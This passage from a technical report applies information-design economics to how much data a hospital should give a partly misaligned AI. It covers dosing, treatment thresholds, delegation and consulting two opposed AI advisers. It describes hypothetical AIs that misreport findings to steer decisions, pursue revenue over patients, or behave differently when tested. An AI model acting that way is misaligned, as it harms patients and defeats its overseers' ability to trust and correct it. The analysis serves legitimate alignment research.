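With a linear target, the hospital never needs a partial signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that this all-or-nothing answer doesn't fit industry-funded studies, which often seem to favour the industry. One explanation they suggest is that real payoffs have a different form.

A curved target is enough to change the answer. If r is the dose that the AI picks after seeing the signal, the same steps as before give a gain of

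2Cov(r, m) − Var(r),

where the covariance and variance are across the signal's possible results. The hospital benefits when the AI's dose rises and falls with need, and pays a price for all movement in the dose.

Rehák and Senkov prove that disclosing nothing is optimal only if the target is exactly linear, with a slope of at most 0 or at least 2. To see why some disclosure helps when the target isn't linear, suppose there are three possible levels of need. Beliefs about three states can change in two independent ways. If the three targets lie on a straight line, r is a fixed function of m, so the hospital can't change the two independently. Otherwise, it can find a signal that always moves r and m by the same amount in the same direction, and the formula then gives a positive gain of Var(m).

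That gain can be tiny. Suppose patients are equally likely to need 4, 6 or 8 mg and the AI wants to give them 8, 6.1 and 4 mg respectively. The target isn't quite linear, so some signal helps, but by the formula above even the best one lowers the hospital's expected loss by less than 0.001. Giving full data to an aligned AI would lower it by 2.67. I don't think the theorem offers much practical guidance when a target is close to a straight line with a bad slope.

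### Which states to pool

Any two states lie on a straight line, so the linear rule applies to each pair. If the slope between two states is strictly between 0 and 2, the hospital prefers to separate them. Otherwise, it prefers to pool them. Rehák and Senkov turn this into a procedure for any finite number of states.

1. Draw a point for each state and link every pair.
2. Delete the link between two states if the slope between them is strictly between 0 and 2.
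3. Reveal any state that has no links left.
4. Among the other states, find the largest groups in which every pair still has a link.
5. Keep a group as a candidate pool if its targets lie on one straight line. Otherwise, try its smaller subgroups. A linked pair always passes.
6. If a state belongs to only one candidate pool, the best signal certainly uses that pool.

In the worked example, the states run from 1 to 5. The AI's preferred action rises by 0.5 from state 1 to state 2, rises by 2.5 at each of the next two steps, and then falls by 3. The slopes between state 1 and the others are all between 0 and 2, so the hospital reveals state 1. Deleting the link between states 2 and 5, whose slope is 0.67, leaves two groups, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. The first lies on a line with a slope of 2.5 and passes. The second doesn't lie on a line, so it splits into the candidates {3, 5} and {4, 5}. State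 2 appears only in {2, 3, 4}, so the signal must use that pool. It must also pool state 5 with state 3, with state 4, or with each of them some of the time. The procedure doesn't determine which, because it ignores the prior, which sometimes matters.

The pool of three states comes from Rehák and Senkov's convention of choosing the less revealing signal when two are equally good for the hospital.

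They give a nearly complete answer for three states. The states are numbered from lowest to highest, and s₁₂ is the slope between states 1 and 2, and so on. A slope is "good" if it is strictly between 0 and 2.

| s₁₂ | s₂₃ | s₁₃ | Best signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | Good | Reveal every state |
| Good | Bad | Good | Reveal 1, pool 2 with 3 |
| Bad | Good | Good | Reveal 3, pool 1 with 2 |
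| Bad | Good | Bad | Pool 1 with 2, and 1 with 3 |
| Good | Bad | Bad | Pool 2 with 3, and 1 with 3 |
| Bad | Bad | Good | Pool 1 with 2, and 2 with 3 |
| Bad | Bad | Bad, slopes not all equal | Two of the three pairs, depending on the slopes and the prior |
| Bad | Bad | Bad, all slopes equal | Reveal nothing |

The combination good, good, bad is missing because s₁₃ is a weighted average of the other two slopes. The hospital therefore never reveals the middle state while pooling the two extremes.

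Suppose patients are equally likely to need 4, 6 or 8 mg, but the AI prefers to give them 4, 7 and 5 mg respectively. Perhaps it gives too much weight to side effects in the sickest patients. The slopes are s₁₂ = 1.5, s₂₃ = −1 and s₁₃ = 0.25, which is the second row of the table. The hospital should tell the AI only which patients need 4 mg. The AI then gives those patients 4 mg and all the others 6 mg, the average of 7 and 5. The losses are 0, 0 and 4, or 1.33 on average. The average loss would be more than twice as large with full data (3.33) or no data (3.11).

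When one state belongs to two pools, the hospital has to randomise. Suppose the AI wants to give 4, 2 and 8 mg to patients who need 4, 6 and 8 mg respectively. The slopes are −1, 3 and 1, so according to the table, the hospital should pool the middle group with each of the others. It does best by sending one message for every patient who needs 4 mg, another for every patient who needs 8 mg, and one of those two messages, chosen by coin toss, for each patient who needs 6 mg. Its average loss is then 2.67, against 4.44 with no data and 5.33 with full data. Neither message identifies a patient's group with certainty, even for the two groups on which the hospital and the AI agree.

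### Switching points in the alignment weight

These rules use slopes, but we can restate the linear one in terms of the alignment weight λ. Suppose the AI maximises λu + (1 − λ)w, where u is −(a − ω)² and w is the same kind of loss around a different dose, which moves by t mg when need rises by 1 mg. The AI's preferred dose is then a weighted average of the two, and its slope is

s = λ + (1 − λ)t.

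It follows that 1 − s = (1 − λ)(1 − t). Since s(2 − s) = 1 − (1 − s)², the gain from full data, as a share of what a fully aligned AI would deliver, is

1 − (1 − λ)²(1 − t)².

Disclosure switches from none to full where this share crosses zero.

| Slope t of the other goal | Full disclosure is best when | Share of the gain at λ = 0.5 | Share of the gain at λ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | λ > 3/4 | −300% | 84% |
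| −1 | λ > 1/2 | 0% | 96% |
| 0 | λ > 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 4 | λ > 2/3 | −125% | 91% |

An AI with t = 0 is biased towards one fixed dose. It underreacts to data but never reacts in the wrong direction, so the hospital should tell it everything. Even at λ = 0.5, the hospital keeps three quarters of the gain it would get with an aligned AI. If t is strictly between 0 and 2, full disclosure is best even when the AI puts no weight on the hospital's payoff. The other goals in the table are more dangerous. With t = −3 and λ = 0.5, the AI is nominally half aligned, but giving it full data causes a loss three times as large as the gain with an aligned AI.

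The payoff changes gradually even where the best signal switches abruptly. For t = −1, a hospital that discloses everything when λ is actually 0.49 loses about 4 percent of the full gain.

Like λ itself, these switching points depend on the units, and they assume that u and w penalise errors equally.

### If the losses are not quadratic

With squared losses, the AI acts on the average of its target, and the hospital's payoff has the same curvature at every belief. The linear rule therefore doesn't depend on the prior, and a constant bias doesn't affect the argument. Suppose instead that the hospital considers any error above 3 mg equally disastrous, and that the AI aims for 4 mg more than each patient needs. With full data, it gives every patient a disastrous dose. If half the patients need 4 mg and half need 8 mg, an AI with no data gives everyone 10 mg, and the patients who need 8 mg are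 fine. Here the bias makes it better to withhold the data.

Catonini and Stepanov (2023), in *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure*, give a condition that doesn't require squared losses. They compare a situation where the AI is taking a low action and wants to go lower with one where it is taking a higher action and wants to go higher. In each, they take the value to the principal of a small increase in the action and divide it by the rate at which the AI's own benefit from a further increase falls. Full disclosure is optimal if the result is always at least as large in the second situation as in the first. They divide by this rate because when it is low, the AI will move a long way once it learns the state, so its response counts for more.

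The condition is sufficient but not necessary for full disclosure to be optimal. With linear targets and squared losses, full disclosure is optimal for slopes between 0 and 2, but the condition holds only for slopes between 0 and 1.

Catonini and Stepanov's main application shows that misalignment in order can also arise outside the quadratic model. A risk-neutral employer knows how productive a worker's effort will be, and the worker receives a fixed share of the output. If the worker is only mildly risk averse (a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1), good news about productivity makes the worker try harder, and full disclosure is best. If the coefficient is above 1, good news makes the worker ease off, because a decent income now takes less effort. Full disclosure is then no longer optimal, because the worker eases off just when effort is most valuable to the employer.

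The finding that something is usually worth revealing also holds here. In *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022) allow general payoffs, provided that the action and the state are each a single number and the party who acts always has one best action. They show that there is always an optimal signal that pools at most two states in each message, and that with three or more states, disclosing nothing is generically not optimal. The paired states can be far apart. In one application from the literature, a regulator designs a stress test that pools the weakest banks it wants to see funded with the strongest banks, the slightly less weak with the slightly less strong, and so on.

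### If the principal doesn't know the target

So far the hospital has known ρ. If the target is linear and the hospital is unsure only about c, nothing changes. If it is unsure about the slope, its expected gain from full data is

(1 − the average of (s − 1)²) × Var(ω),

so uncertainty about the slope always counts against disclosure. An AI whose slope is equally likely to be −0.5 or 2.5 has an average slope of 1, the same as a fully aligned AI. But the average of (s − 1)² is 2.25, and the hospital should disclose nothing.

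The same formula covers an AI that is fully aligned with probability α and otherwise has slope t. The hospital keeps a share 1 − (1 − α)(1 − t)² of the gain. This differs from the formula for λ only in that 1 − α is not squared, so the switching points are higher. For t = −1, disclosure becomes worthwhile at α = 3/4 instead of λ = 1/2, and for t = −3, at α = 15/16 instead of λ = 3/4. If an AI is described as 60 percent aligned and its other goal has slope −1, the hospital should disclose everything if the 60 percent is a weight (λ) and nothing if it is a probability (α).

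## The best signal when the AI needs more or less evidence to act

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether the hospital gives a patient the risky treatment. An AI that only partly shares the hospital's goals may agree with it about every patient whose outcome is certain but disagree about uncertain cases, because the AI requires a higher or lower chance of success before treating.

The AI that cares about saving money is an example. If treatment succeeds with probability p and lowers w by 1, the AI's expected payoff from treating is

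λ(2p − 1) − (1 − λ) = 2λp − 1.

The AI's threshold is therefore 1/(2λ), while the hospital's is 0.5.

### Conclusive data

Suppose first that the hospital's data show with certainty whether treatment will succeed, so that p is always 0 or 1. Any AI with λ above 1/2 has a threshold below 1, so it treats exactly the patients the hospital would treat, and full disclosure gives the hospital its best possible payoff. In the original example, where treatment helps 40 of every 100 patients, that payoff is 0.4 per patient, whether λ is 1 or 0.51. The hospital gets the same payoff with an AI that likes revenue, because that AI's threshold of 1 − 1/(2λ) is above 0.

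This result requires the two parties to agree on what to do when they know the truth. The prosecutor and the judge don't, so the prosecutor gains by hiding part of it. The result also requires conclusive data, which hospitals rarely have. A difference in thresholds matters for patients whose cases are still uncertain after the hospital has told the AI everything it knows.

### Three groups of patients

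We constructed an example to show what the hospital should do about those patients. The hospital's best data sort them into three equal groups, with success chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Full disclosure now means telling the AI each patient's group. Treating a patient in these groups is worth an average of −0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 to the hospital, respectively. The hospital therefore wants the AI to treat only the upper two groups, for an average of (0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 1/3 across all patients. No signal can give a higher average. As in the courtroom model, we assume that an indifferent AI does what the hospital prefers.

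If λ is at least 5/6, the AI's threshold is at most 0.6. Full disclosure works because the AI treats both upper groups.

If λ is between 2/3 and 5/6, the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.75. An AI that knows each patient's group treats only the top group, and the hospital gets 0.8/3 = 4/15. But if the hospital pools the upper two groups, the AI knows only that their average chance is 0.75, so it treats both groups and the hospital gets 1/3 again.

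If λ is between 5/9 and 2/3, the threshold is between 0.75 and 0.9, and the AI would refuse to treat that pool. The hospital can still pool the top group with part of the middle one. At λ = 5/8 the threshold is 0.8. Each patient from the top group is 0.1 above it and each patient from the middle group is 0.2 below it, so the pool can hold one middle patient for every two top patients. The hospital therefore includes half of the middle group, chosen at random, and gets (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2)/3 = 0.3. In general, the share it can include is

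(9λ − 5)/(5 − 6λ),

which rises from 0 at λ = 5/9 to 1 at λ = 2/3.

If λ is below 5/9, the threshold is above 0.9 and the AI never treats anyone, whatever the hospital tells it.

| Alignment weight λ | AI's threshold | A best signal | Hospital's payoff | Payoff under full disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5/6 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Reveal every group | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 to 5/6 | 0.6 to 0.75 | Pool the upper two groups | 1/3 | 4/15 |
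| 5/9 to 2/3 | 0.75 to 0.9 | Pool the top group with part of the middle one | 4/15 to 1/3 | 4/15 |
| Below 5/9 | Above 0.9 | Any | 0 | 0 |

For some of these signals, another signal does equally well. For instance, when λ is above 5/6, pooling the upper two groups does as well as revealing them. Disclosing nothing is always worse when λ is at least 5/9. The average chance across all three groups is 0.53, so an AI with no data treats nobody unless λ is at least 15/16. It then treats everybody, which gives a payoff of 1/15.

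*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the general rule for a sender who knows the receiver's threshold and wants action more often than the receiver does. The sender should recommend action in every state where it wants action, if the receiver would follow that recommendation. Otherwise, it should start from the most favourable states and recommend action in as many as it can while the receiver still follows the recommendation.

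When the AI is too eager to treat, the hospital should group the borderline patients with the likely failures, instead of with the likely successes as it does when the AI is too cautious. Suppose the middle group's chance is 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the AI likes revenue and has λ = 0.75, which makes its threshold 1/3. With full data, the AI treats the middle group against the hospital's wishes, and the hospital gets 0.2. If the hospital pools the lower two groups, their average chance is 0.25, so the AI treats neither and the hospital gets 4/15, or about 0.27.

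### Why there is no sudden switch

With squared losses and a linear target, the graph of the hospital's payoff against the AI's belief bends the same way everywhere. Changing λ can reverse the bend only across the whole graph at once, so the best signal switches suddenly.

With a threshold, the hospital's payoff is 0 at every belief where the AI refuses to treat. The payoff jumps at the threshold and then rises linearly. When λ = 5/8, for example, it jumps from 0 to 0.6 at a belief of 0.8. Changing λ moves the threshold, and the hospital adjusts the pool so that the AI's belief still reaches it.

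According to *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022), the sudden switch is a special case. Their sender doesn't know the receiver's exact threshold, and cares partly about the receiver's payoff and partly about getting a yes. One of the two extreme signals is best for every prior and every weight on the receiver's payoff only if the threshold follows an exponential distribution, which they call a knife-edge case.

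The payoffs follow the opposite pattern from the signals. With squared losses, a small mistake about λ lowers the payoff only slightly. In the three-group example, the payoff falls from 4/15 to 0 as soon as λ drops below 5/9. A hospital that pools can face a similar drop at other values of λ.

### Leaving a margin for error

Suppose the hospital believes that λ is 5/8 and pools half of the middle group, but λ is really 0.62. The AI's threshold is then about 0.806, just above the pool's average of 0.8, so the AI treats nobody. The hospital gets nothing, although full disclosure would have given it 4/15.

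The hospital can fix this by pooling less. If the threshold is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.85, the hospital should include only a fifth of the middle group, which brings the pool's average to 0.85. The AI then treats the pool in either case, and the hospital gets 0.28. If it included the whole middle group, it would get either 1/3 or nothing with equal probability, which averages 1/6. In an earlier version of the 2022 paper, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2019) prove for a broad class of distributions that a sender who is less certain about the threshold should reveal more.

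The assumption about ties is harmless if the AI always picks the action it prefers. If the hospital includes 40 percent of the middle group instead of half, the pool's average rises to 0.814. An AI with λ = 5/8 then strictly prefers to treat, and the hospital loses less than 0.01.

An inconsistent AI is a bigger problem. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver whose chance of acting rises smoothly with its expected gain and is one half when it is indifferent. If an AI with λ = 5/8 behaves like this and treats 92 percent of the patients it knows to be in the top group, pooling half of the middle group gives the hospital 0.15, compared with about 0.25 under full disclosure. Feng and colleagues prove that the sender should give a less rational receiver at least as much information as a more rational one. They also show that a signal designed for a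 perfectly rational receiver can earn as little as 50 percent of what the sender could get if it knew how rational the receiver was, while a signal designed to allow for irrationality always earns at least 89.96 percent. Those percentages assume a sender who wants action in every state. The hospital doesn't, but the same reason for pooling less applies to it.

Partial pools also require the hospital to randomise. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *On Monotone Persuasion*, point out that some senders, such as a bank regulator that publishes stress-test scores, can't do this credibly. They show that a sender restricted to simple cut-offs should use the same borderline group as before, but must either pool or reveal all of it. At λ = 5/8, pooling the whole middle group would lower the average to 0.75, and the AI would treat nobody. The hospital should therefore reveal that group and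 accept 4/15 instead of 0.3.

### A decision-maker with private information

So far the AI has known only what the hospital told it. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies a human decision-maker who also has his own information, with the algorithm as the principal's tool. Xu's motivating example is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The service automatically investigates cases with high enough scores, and a social worker decides whether to investigate the rest. Xu supposes that the worker investigates too rarely because investigating takes effort, but that he notices things the algorithm can't.

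There are two states and two actions, and the two parties agree at certainty but have different thresholds. Events unfold in this order:

1. The principal designs the algorithm, up to some maximum level of informativeness.
2. Both parties see its prediction.
3. The principal either acts on the prediction herself or delegates the decision.
4. If she delegates, the agent combines the prediction with a private signal and acts.

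Without the limit in the first step, the principal would choose an algorithm that reveals the state and would never need the agent.

Xu calls the range between the two thresholds the *disagreement interval*. The agent's private signal is either good or bad news, so he has two possible final beliefs. Delegation is strictly better for the principal exactly when one belief is below the whole interval and the other is above it. The agent's information then changes the decision, and the principal would have made the same choice if she had seen that information.

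In an example with our own numbers, a doctor treats only if the chance of success is at least 2/3, while the hospital's threshold is still 0.5. The doctor's private impression of each patient is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not treatment would succeed. If the algorithm estimates the chance of success at 0.5, the doctor's final belief is either 0.8 or 0.2. The hospital should then delegate, because it gets 0.3 per patient by delegating and 0 by deciding alone. If the algorithm estimates the chance at 0.85, the doctor's final belief is either 0.96 or 0.59. At 0.59 he refuses to treat, although the hospital would want him to, so delegating gives the hospital 0.65 per patient, less than the 0.7 it would get by deciding itself to treat everyone.

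A better-informed agent can therefore be worse for a principal who has to delegate. For patients at 0.85, a doctor whose impressions were right only 60 percent of the time would never change his mind, and the hospital would get 0.7. If his impressions were right 80 percent of the time, the hospital would get 0.65. At 90 percent it would get 0.75, because his doubts would then be strong enough for the hospital to share them. If the hospital can decide for itself, a better-informed doctor never makes it worse off.

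### Strong on one side only

More surprisingly, Xu finds that when the most informative algorithm isn't the best one, the principal should almost always make one of the algorithm's two predictions as strong as possible and weaken the other.

Suppose the same doctor has 250 patients. The hospital's best test proves that treatment will succeed for 50 of them and leaves each of the other 200 with a 0.3 chance of success. After a negative result, even a good impression raises the doctor's belief that treatment will succeed only to 0.63, below his threshold of 2/3, so he treats none of the 200. The hospital gets a total of 50 from the patients with a positive result.

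With no test, each patient's chance is 0.44. The doctor treats whenever his impression is good, and the hospital's total is 60. The test does harm because its negative results stop the doctor from using what he knows.

The hospital does best if it reports a negative result for 10 of the 50 patients who tested positive, chosen at random. The chance of success after a reported negative is then 70 in 210, or 1/3, and a good impression raises the doctor's belief to exactly 2/3. He treats the patients with a reported negative and a good impression, which contributes 28 to the hospital's total. The reported positives contribute another 40, bringing the total to 68. With the original test and a doctor who shared the hospital's threshold, the total would have been 70.

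The hospital leaves the positive result as strong as possible because the doctor already does what the hospital wants after seeing one. It weakens the negative result just enough that the doctor's own good news can still persuade him, since weakening it further would throw away information. The best algorithm here therefore has some false negatives but no false positives. If the agent is too eager to act, the best algorithm has some false positives but no false negatives. One-sided limits also come up when the principal doesn't know whether an AI is aligned or opposed.

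Xu concludes that two policies that sound sensible can backfire when preferences differ. Always keeping a person in charge of the decision leaves the hospital 0.05 worse off per patient when the prediction is 0.85, and the most accurate test leaves it 10 worse off in total than no test. She suggests this could explain why algorithms have often failed to improve human decisions. In one study she cites, clinicians choosing antidepressants did no better with algorithmic help and did worse than the algorithm alone. Her model could explain that result, but so could clinicians ignoring or misunderstanding the algorithm. Xu leaves estimating people's biases from data to future work.

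### From a human agent to an AI

Xu's mathematics doesn't require the agent to be human. An AI that reads scans in ways its operators can't follow has private information in her sense, so the test for delegation applies to it if the other assumptions hold. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for AI directly. If an AI's values differ from the principal's, it must be almost perfectly aligned before the principal should hand over every kind of problem, but it can be rational to hand over particular kinds to a moderately misaligned AI that is sufficiently more accurate than the principal or can do more.

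The assumption that applies least well to an AI is that the principal knows the agent's threshold and the quality of his private signal. Xu assumes this for convenience, and it is a strong assumption even for a social worker. A hospital could estimate an AI's threshold by giving it many cases with known chances of success, but the estimate would be wrong if the AI behaved differently when tested. In the example with 250 patients, the best test leaves the doctor indifferent between treating and not treating after a negative result and a good impression, so an AI with a slightly higher threshold would treat none of those 210 patients. The hospital's total would be 40, less than with the original test or with no test.

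However, the hospital has more control over an AI's private information than over a doctor's, because it can often decide which records and tools the AI may use, while it can't switch off a doctor's intuition. If the hospital has to leave the decision to the AI, giving it an extra source can still hurt the hospital, even if the source is accurate. For patients at 0.85, raising the accuracy of the private signal from 60 to 80 percent made the hospital worse off.

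## When closer alignment calls for more information, and when it does not

The best signal does not always become more informative as alignment improves, even though full disclosure is best for a fully aligned AI and no disclosure is best for a fully opposed one. In the example with three groups of patients, full disclosure is a best signal at λ = 5/9 and again from λ = 5/6 upwards, but pooling is strictly better in between.

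### How the shape of the payoff affects disclosure

Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, ask which changes in the payoff of a signal's designer lead the designer to disclose more, whatever the prior. They call the designer's expected payoff at each posterior the *interim payoff*, and assume that it depends only on m, the state's average under that posterior. If treatment either works or fails, m is the probability that it works. They count a signal as more informative if it spreads m out more.

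Let f(m) be the interim payoff before some change and g(m) the interim payoff after it. Pick two values x and y and draw a straight line between those points on the graph of f. If the graph never rises above the line, the designer can't lose by splitting a belief between x and y into those two extremes. In symbols, the condition is

f(αx + (1 − α)y) ≤ αf(x) + (1 − α)f(y) for every α between 0 and 1.

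The payoff g is *coarsely more convex* than f if g satisfies this condition for every pair x and y for which f does, and satisfies it strictly wherever f satisfies it strictly. Adding a convex function to f always gives a payoff that is coarsely more convex than f.

If g is coarsely more convex than f, the best signal under g is never strictly less informative than the best signal under f. Otherwise, for some prior, the designer should switch to a strictly less informative signal.

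"Not strictly less informative" is weaker than "more informative", because many pairs of signals have no ranking. Suppose the best signal at first reveals only whether a patient needs more than some dose X, and that the hospital's payoff then becomes more convex for low doses and stays the same for high ones. In the case that Curello and Sinander construct, the best signal now reveals the exact need of every patient below some lower dose and sends the same message for everyone else. The AI learns more about the mildest cases, but it no longer learns whether the other patients need more than X.

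To rule this out, the original payoff must have the *crater property*. Wherever the graph of f has a valley (a stretch that bends upwards) between two hills (stretches that bend downwards), any tangent to the left hill and any tangent to the right hill must cross on or below the graph. Roughly, the valley has to be wide and shallow with steep walls, like a crater. For reasonably smooth payoffs, the property is necessary and sufficient for every coarsely more convex payoff to call for at least as much information under every prior.

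A graph without a valley between two hills passes the test automatically. This includes S-shaped graphs, which arise, for example, when the principal simply wants the AI to say yes and the principal's belief about the AI's threshold has a single peak. By contrast, a payoff that becomes coarsely *less* convex reliably calls for less information only if it started out convex everywhere or concave everywhere.

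With only two states, any increase in coarse convexity leads to at least as much disclosure, even without the crater property. Two-state examples, including several in this report, are therefore a poor guide to problems with more states. When the payoff depends on two or more averages, the guarantee holds only for payoffs that are convex everywhere or concave everywhere. This restriction applies to the hospital's payoff when the AI's target is curved, because that payoff then depends on both the average need and the AI's average preferred dose.

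### If the designer comes to share the other party's goal

Suppose the designer starts to care about the other party's payoff as well as its own. The other party picks its best action at each belief, so its interim payoff is convex, as we saw for the fully aligned AI. An increasing convex function of that payoff is also convex, so adding it to the designer's payoff makes the designer's interim payoff coarsely more convex. The simplest case adds a fixed multiple ρ of the other party's payoff.

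In the courtroom example, suppose the judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the prosecutor now gets 1 for a conviction, plus ρ times the judge's payoff. Under the original investigation, the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants and gets 70 percent of verdicts right, so the prosecutor gets 0.6 + 0.7ρ. A fully revealing investigation gives him 0.3 + ρ. He should therefore keep the original investigation if ρ is below 1 and reveal everything if ρ is above 1.

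The result can fail if the function is concave. Curello and Sinander point out that concavity is a natural assumption, because it captures a dislike of inequality in how well the other party expects to do. We constructed an example in which a patient decides about treatment instead of an AI. Treatment works for half of patients. A patient values successful treatment at 100, failed treatment at 0 and no treatment at 4. The hospital has its usual payoff of 1, −1 or 0.

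A hospital that cares only about its own payoff should reveal everything, because it then gets 0.5 per patient, compared with 0 if it reveals nothing and every patient chooses treatment. Now suppose the hospital adds to its own payoff the square root of the patient's expected payoff after hearing the news.

| What the patient learns | Hospital's original payoff | Average square root of the patient's expected payoff | Total |
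| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.5 | (10 + 2)/2 = 6 | 6.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | √50 ≈ 7.07 | 7.07 |

The hospital should now reveal nothing, and no partial signal does better. It cares more about patients than before but tells them less, even though they would average 52 with full information and only 50 without it. It withholds the information because bad news would leave some patients with much worse prospects than others. If the hospital took the square root of each patient's actual outcome instead of the outcome the patient expected, full disclosure would be best again.

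### If training changes the AI instead

These results are about changes in the payoff of the party who designs the signal. Training an AI changes the payoff of the party who acts on it, which changes the action it takes at each belief. The two kinds of change can have opposite effects. In the courtroom example:

- If the prosecutor comes to care enough about correct verdicts, he should reveal everything.
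- If the judge comes to care enough about convictions, he should reveal nothing.

To see why, suppose an AI takes the judge's place and maximises λ times the prosecutor's payoff plus (1 − λ) times the judge's. It convicts when the probability of guilt is at least (1 − 2λ)/(2 − 2λ).

| Alignment weight λ | AI's threshold | Innocent defendants the best investigation implicates, out of 70 | Convictions, out of 100 |
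| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 50 | 80 |
| 2/7 | 0.3 | 70 | 100 |

As the AI becomes more aligned with the prosecutor, he needs less evidence to persuade it, and the best investigation becomes less informative. At λ = 2/7 the AI convicts everyone without any investigation.

More alignment can therefore call for less information, but it can't make the principal worse off here. Take any belief, and let U(a) and W(a) be the expected values of the principal's payoff and the other goal if the AI takes action a. Choosing the best action for the AI means maximising kU + W, where k = λ/(1 − λ). If the AI chooses a when k is low and a′ when k rises to k′, then

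kU(a) + W(a) ≥ kU(a′) + W(a′) and k′U(a′) + W(a′) ≥ k′U(a) + W(a).

Adding the two inequalities gives (k′ − k)(U(a′) − U(a)) ≥ 0, so the new action is at least as good for the principal as the old one. This holds at every belief, and therefore for every signal. If the rival goal and its units stay fixed, a principal who trains an AI to have a higher λ can leave the data unchanged and do at least as well as before. The principal may do better by changing the data, but has to work out the new signal for each case.

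Curello and Sinander also apply their theorems to delegation, in which an agent already has the information and the principal decides how much freedom to give it. Shrinking a constant gap between the two parties' preferences never leads the principal to allow strictly less discretion. Under further conditions, such as a suitably bell-shaped distribution of the agent's information and a gap that isn't too large, it leads the principal to allow at least as much discretion. The ally principle is the idea that a principal should give more freedom to a closer ally. Curello and Sinander note that it does not hold in general if the principal can use any mechanism.

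### When a little alignment is worse than none

A higher λ is guaranteed to do no harm when an AI acts on data the principal provides, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a principal who relies on what AIs report. *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who consults two parties before choosing between two options. One always wants the first option and the other always wants the second. Each has private information, and the principal commits in advance to a rule that turns their reports into a decision.

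The principal can often still learn something from them. In the main example, each party knows how good its own option is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The principal gets 1 for choosing the better option and −1 for choosing the worse one. The best rule is to choose the option with the higher reported value, unless the two reports differ by more than 0.5, in which case the principal chooses the other option. If one party is truthful, the other's option is chosen half the time whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. The principal chooses correctly in 75 percent of cases and gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for a coin toss.

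The rule requires the principal to choose the worse option when the gap is large, which is the price of keeping the parties honest. It also requires two features of the information:

- The effect of one party's information on the principal's payoff has to depend on what the other party knows. If the two effects simply add up, the principal gains nothing.
- Each party has to know something that the other can't predict. If each has one of two possible findings and these are correlated at all, no rule that uses their reports keeps both parties honest.

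The second requirement could be a problem for a hospital that consults two AIs with access to the same scans. Kattwinkel and colleagues note that even a small chance of catching a lie would help, provided the correlation is weak enough.

They then let both parties care about the principal's payoff. If v is the principal's payoff from the first option, and the second option is worth 0, the parties' payoffs from the first option are 1 + αv and −1 + αv. Here α measures how much the parties care, not the alignment probability. Alignment is *weak* if each party, given its own information, still prefers its own option on average. When information is independent and the principal is initially indifferent, they prove that if a useful rule exists under weak alignment, one also exists with no alignment. The reverse isn't generally true.

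A small example of our own shows how alignment can do harm. Two AIs advise a hospital on whether to treat a patient. One always argues for treatment and the other always argues against it. Each has a private finding that is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other's. Treatment is worth 9 to the hospital if both findings are good, −1 if they differ and −7 if both are bad. Always treating and never treating are both worth 0 on average.

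With α = 0, the hospital can treat whenever the two reports match. Each AI then gets its way half the time whatever it reports, so both can be honest, and the hospital averages (9 − 7)/4 = 0.5. The hospital has to treat patients with two bad findings, but the gain from those with two good findings outweighs the loss.

With α = 0.1, each AI still prefers its own option in every case, but both lie when their own finding is bad. If the AI that favours treatment tells the truth about a bad finding, the hospital treats when the other finding is also bad, and the AI's payoff is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it lies, the hospital treats when the other finding is good, and the payoff is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The other finding is equally likely to be good or bad, so the AI does better by lying. The AI that opposes treatment lies because it too would rather avoid the worst outcome for the hospital.

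No other rule solves the problem. A rule that uses the reports would have to make treatment less likely overall when the reports match than when they differ to keep the AI that favours treatment honest, and more likely to keep the other AI honest. No rule can do both, so the hospital is left with 0.

With α = 0.3, the AI that favours treatment no longer chooses it when its own finding is bad, because treating would then give the hospital an average payoff of −4. The hospital can let that AI decide and get an average payoff of (9 − 1)/4 = 2.

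| How much the AIs care about the hospital's payoff (α) | What the hospital can get |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | At least 2 |

Kattwinkel and colleagues give the same explanation for the general result. A rule that keeps opposed parties honest may involve deliberately wrong decisions, and parties who share in the harm from those decisions have a reason to misreport to prevent them. Weak alignment doesn't always have this effect. In their example with a scale from 0 to 1, the original rule still works, because telling the truth also gets the principal the best result that each party's report can achieve. A principal who makes two opposed AIs slightly more aligned should therefore check that the rule for using their reports still works.

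### Agreement about actions can be misleading

Even with a single adviser, how often it agrees with the principal may be a poor guide to how useful its advice will be. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study an adviser who publicly commits to an investigation but sees the result privately and can then say anything. With two states, 0 and 1, they define the adviser's *marginal incentive* for an action as its payoff from that action in state 1 minus its payoff in state 0. If the adviser's marginal incentives rank the actions in the opposite order to the principal's marginal incentives, the adviser can't convey any information, even if both rank all actions identically in one state.

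Suppose an AI adviser gets a payoff of 1 if the hospital treats a patient whom treatment helps, 3 if it treats one whom treatment harms, perhaps because complications bring in more revenue, and 0 if it doesn't treat. The AI agrees with the hospital about every patient who would benefit, but its marginal incentive for treatment is 1 − 3 = −2, while the hospital's is 1 − (−1) = 2. The AI gains from treatment whether it helps or harms the patient, so the hospital can't learn anything from its advice.

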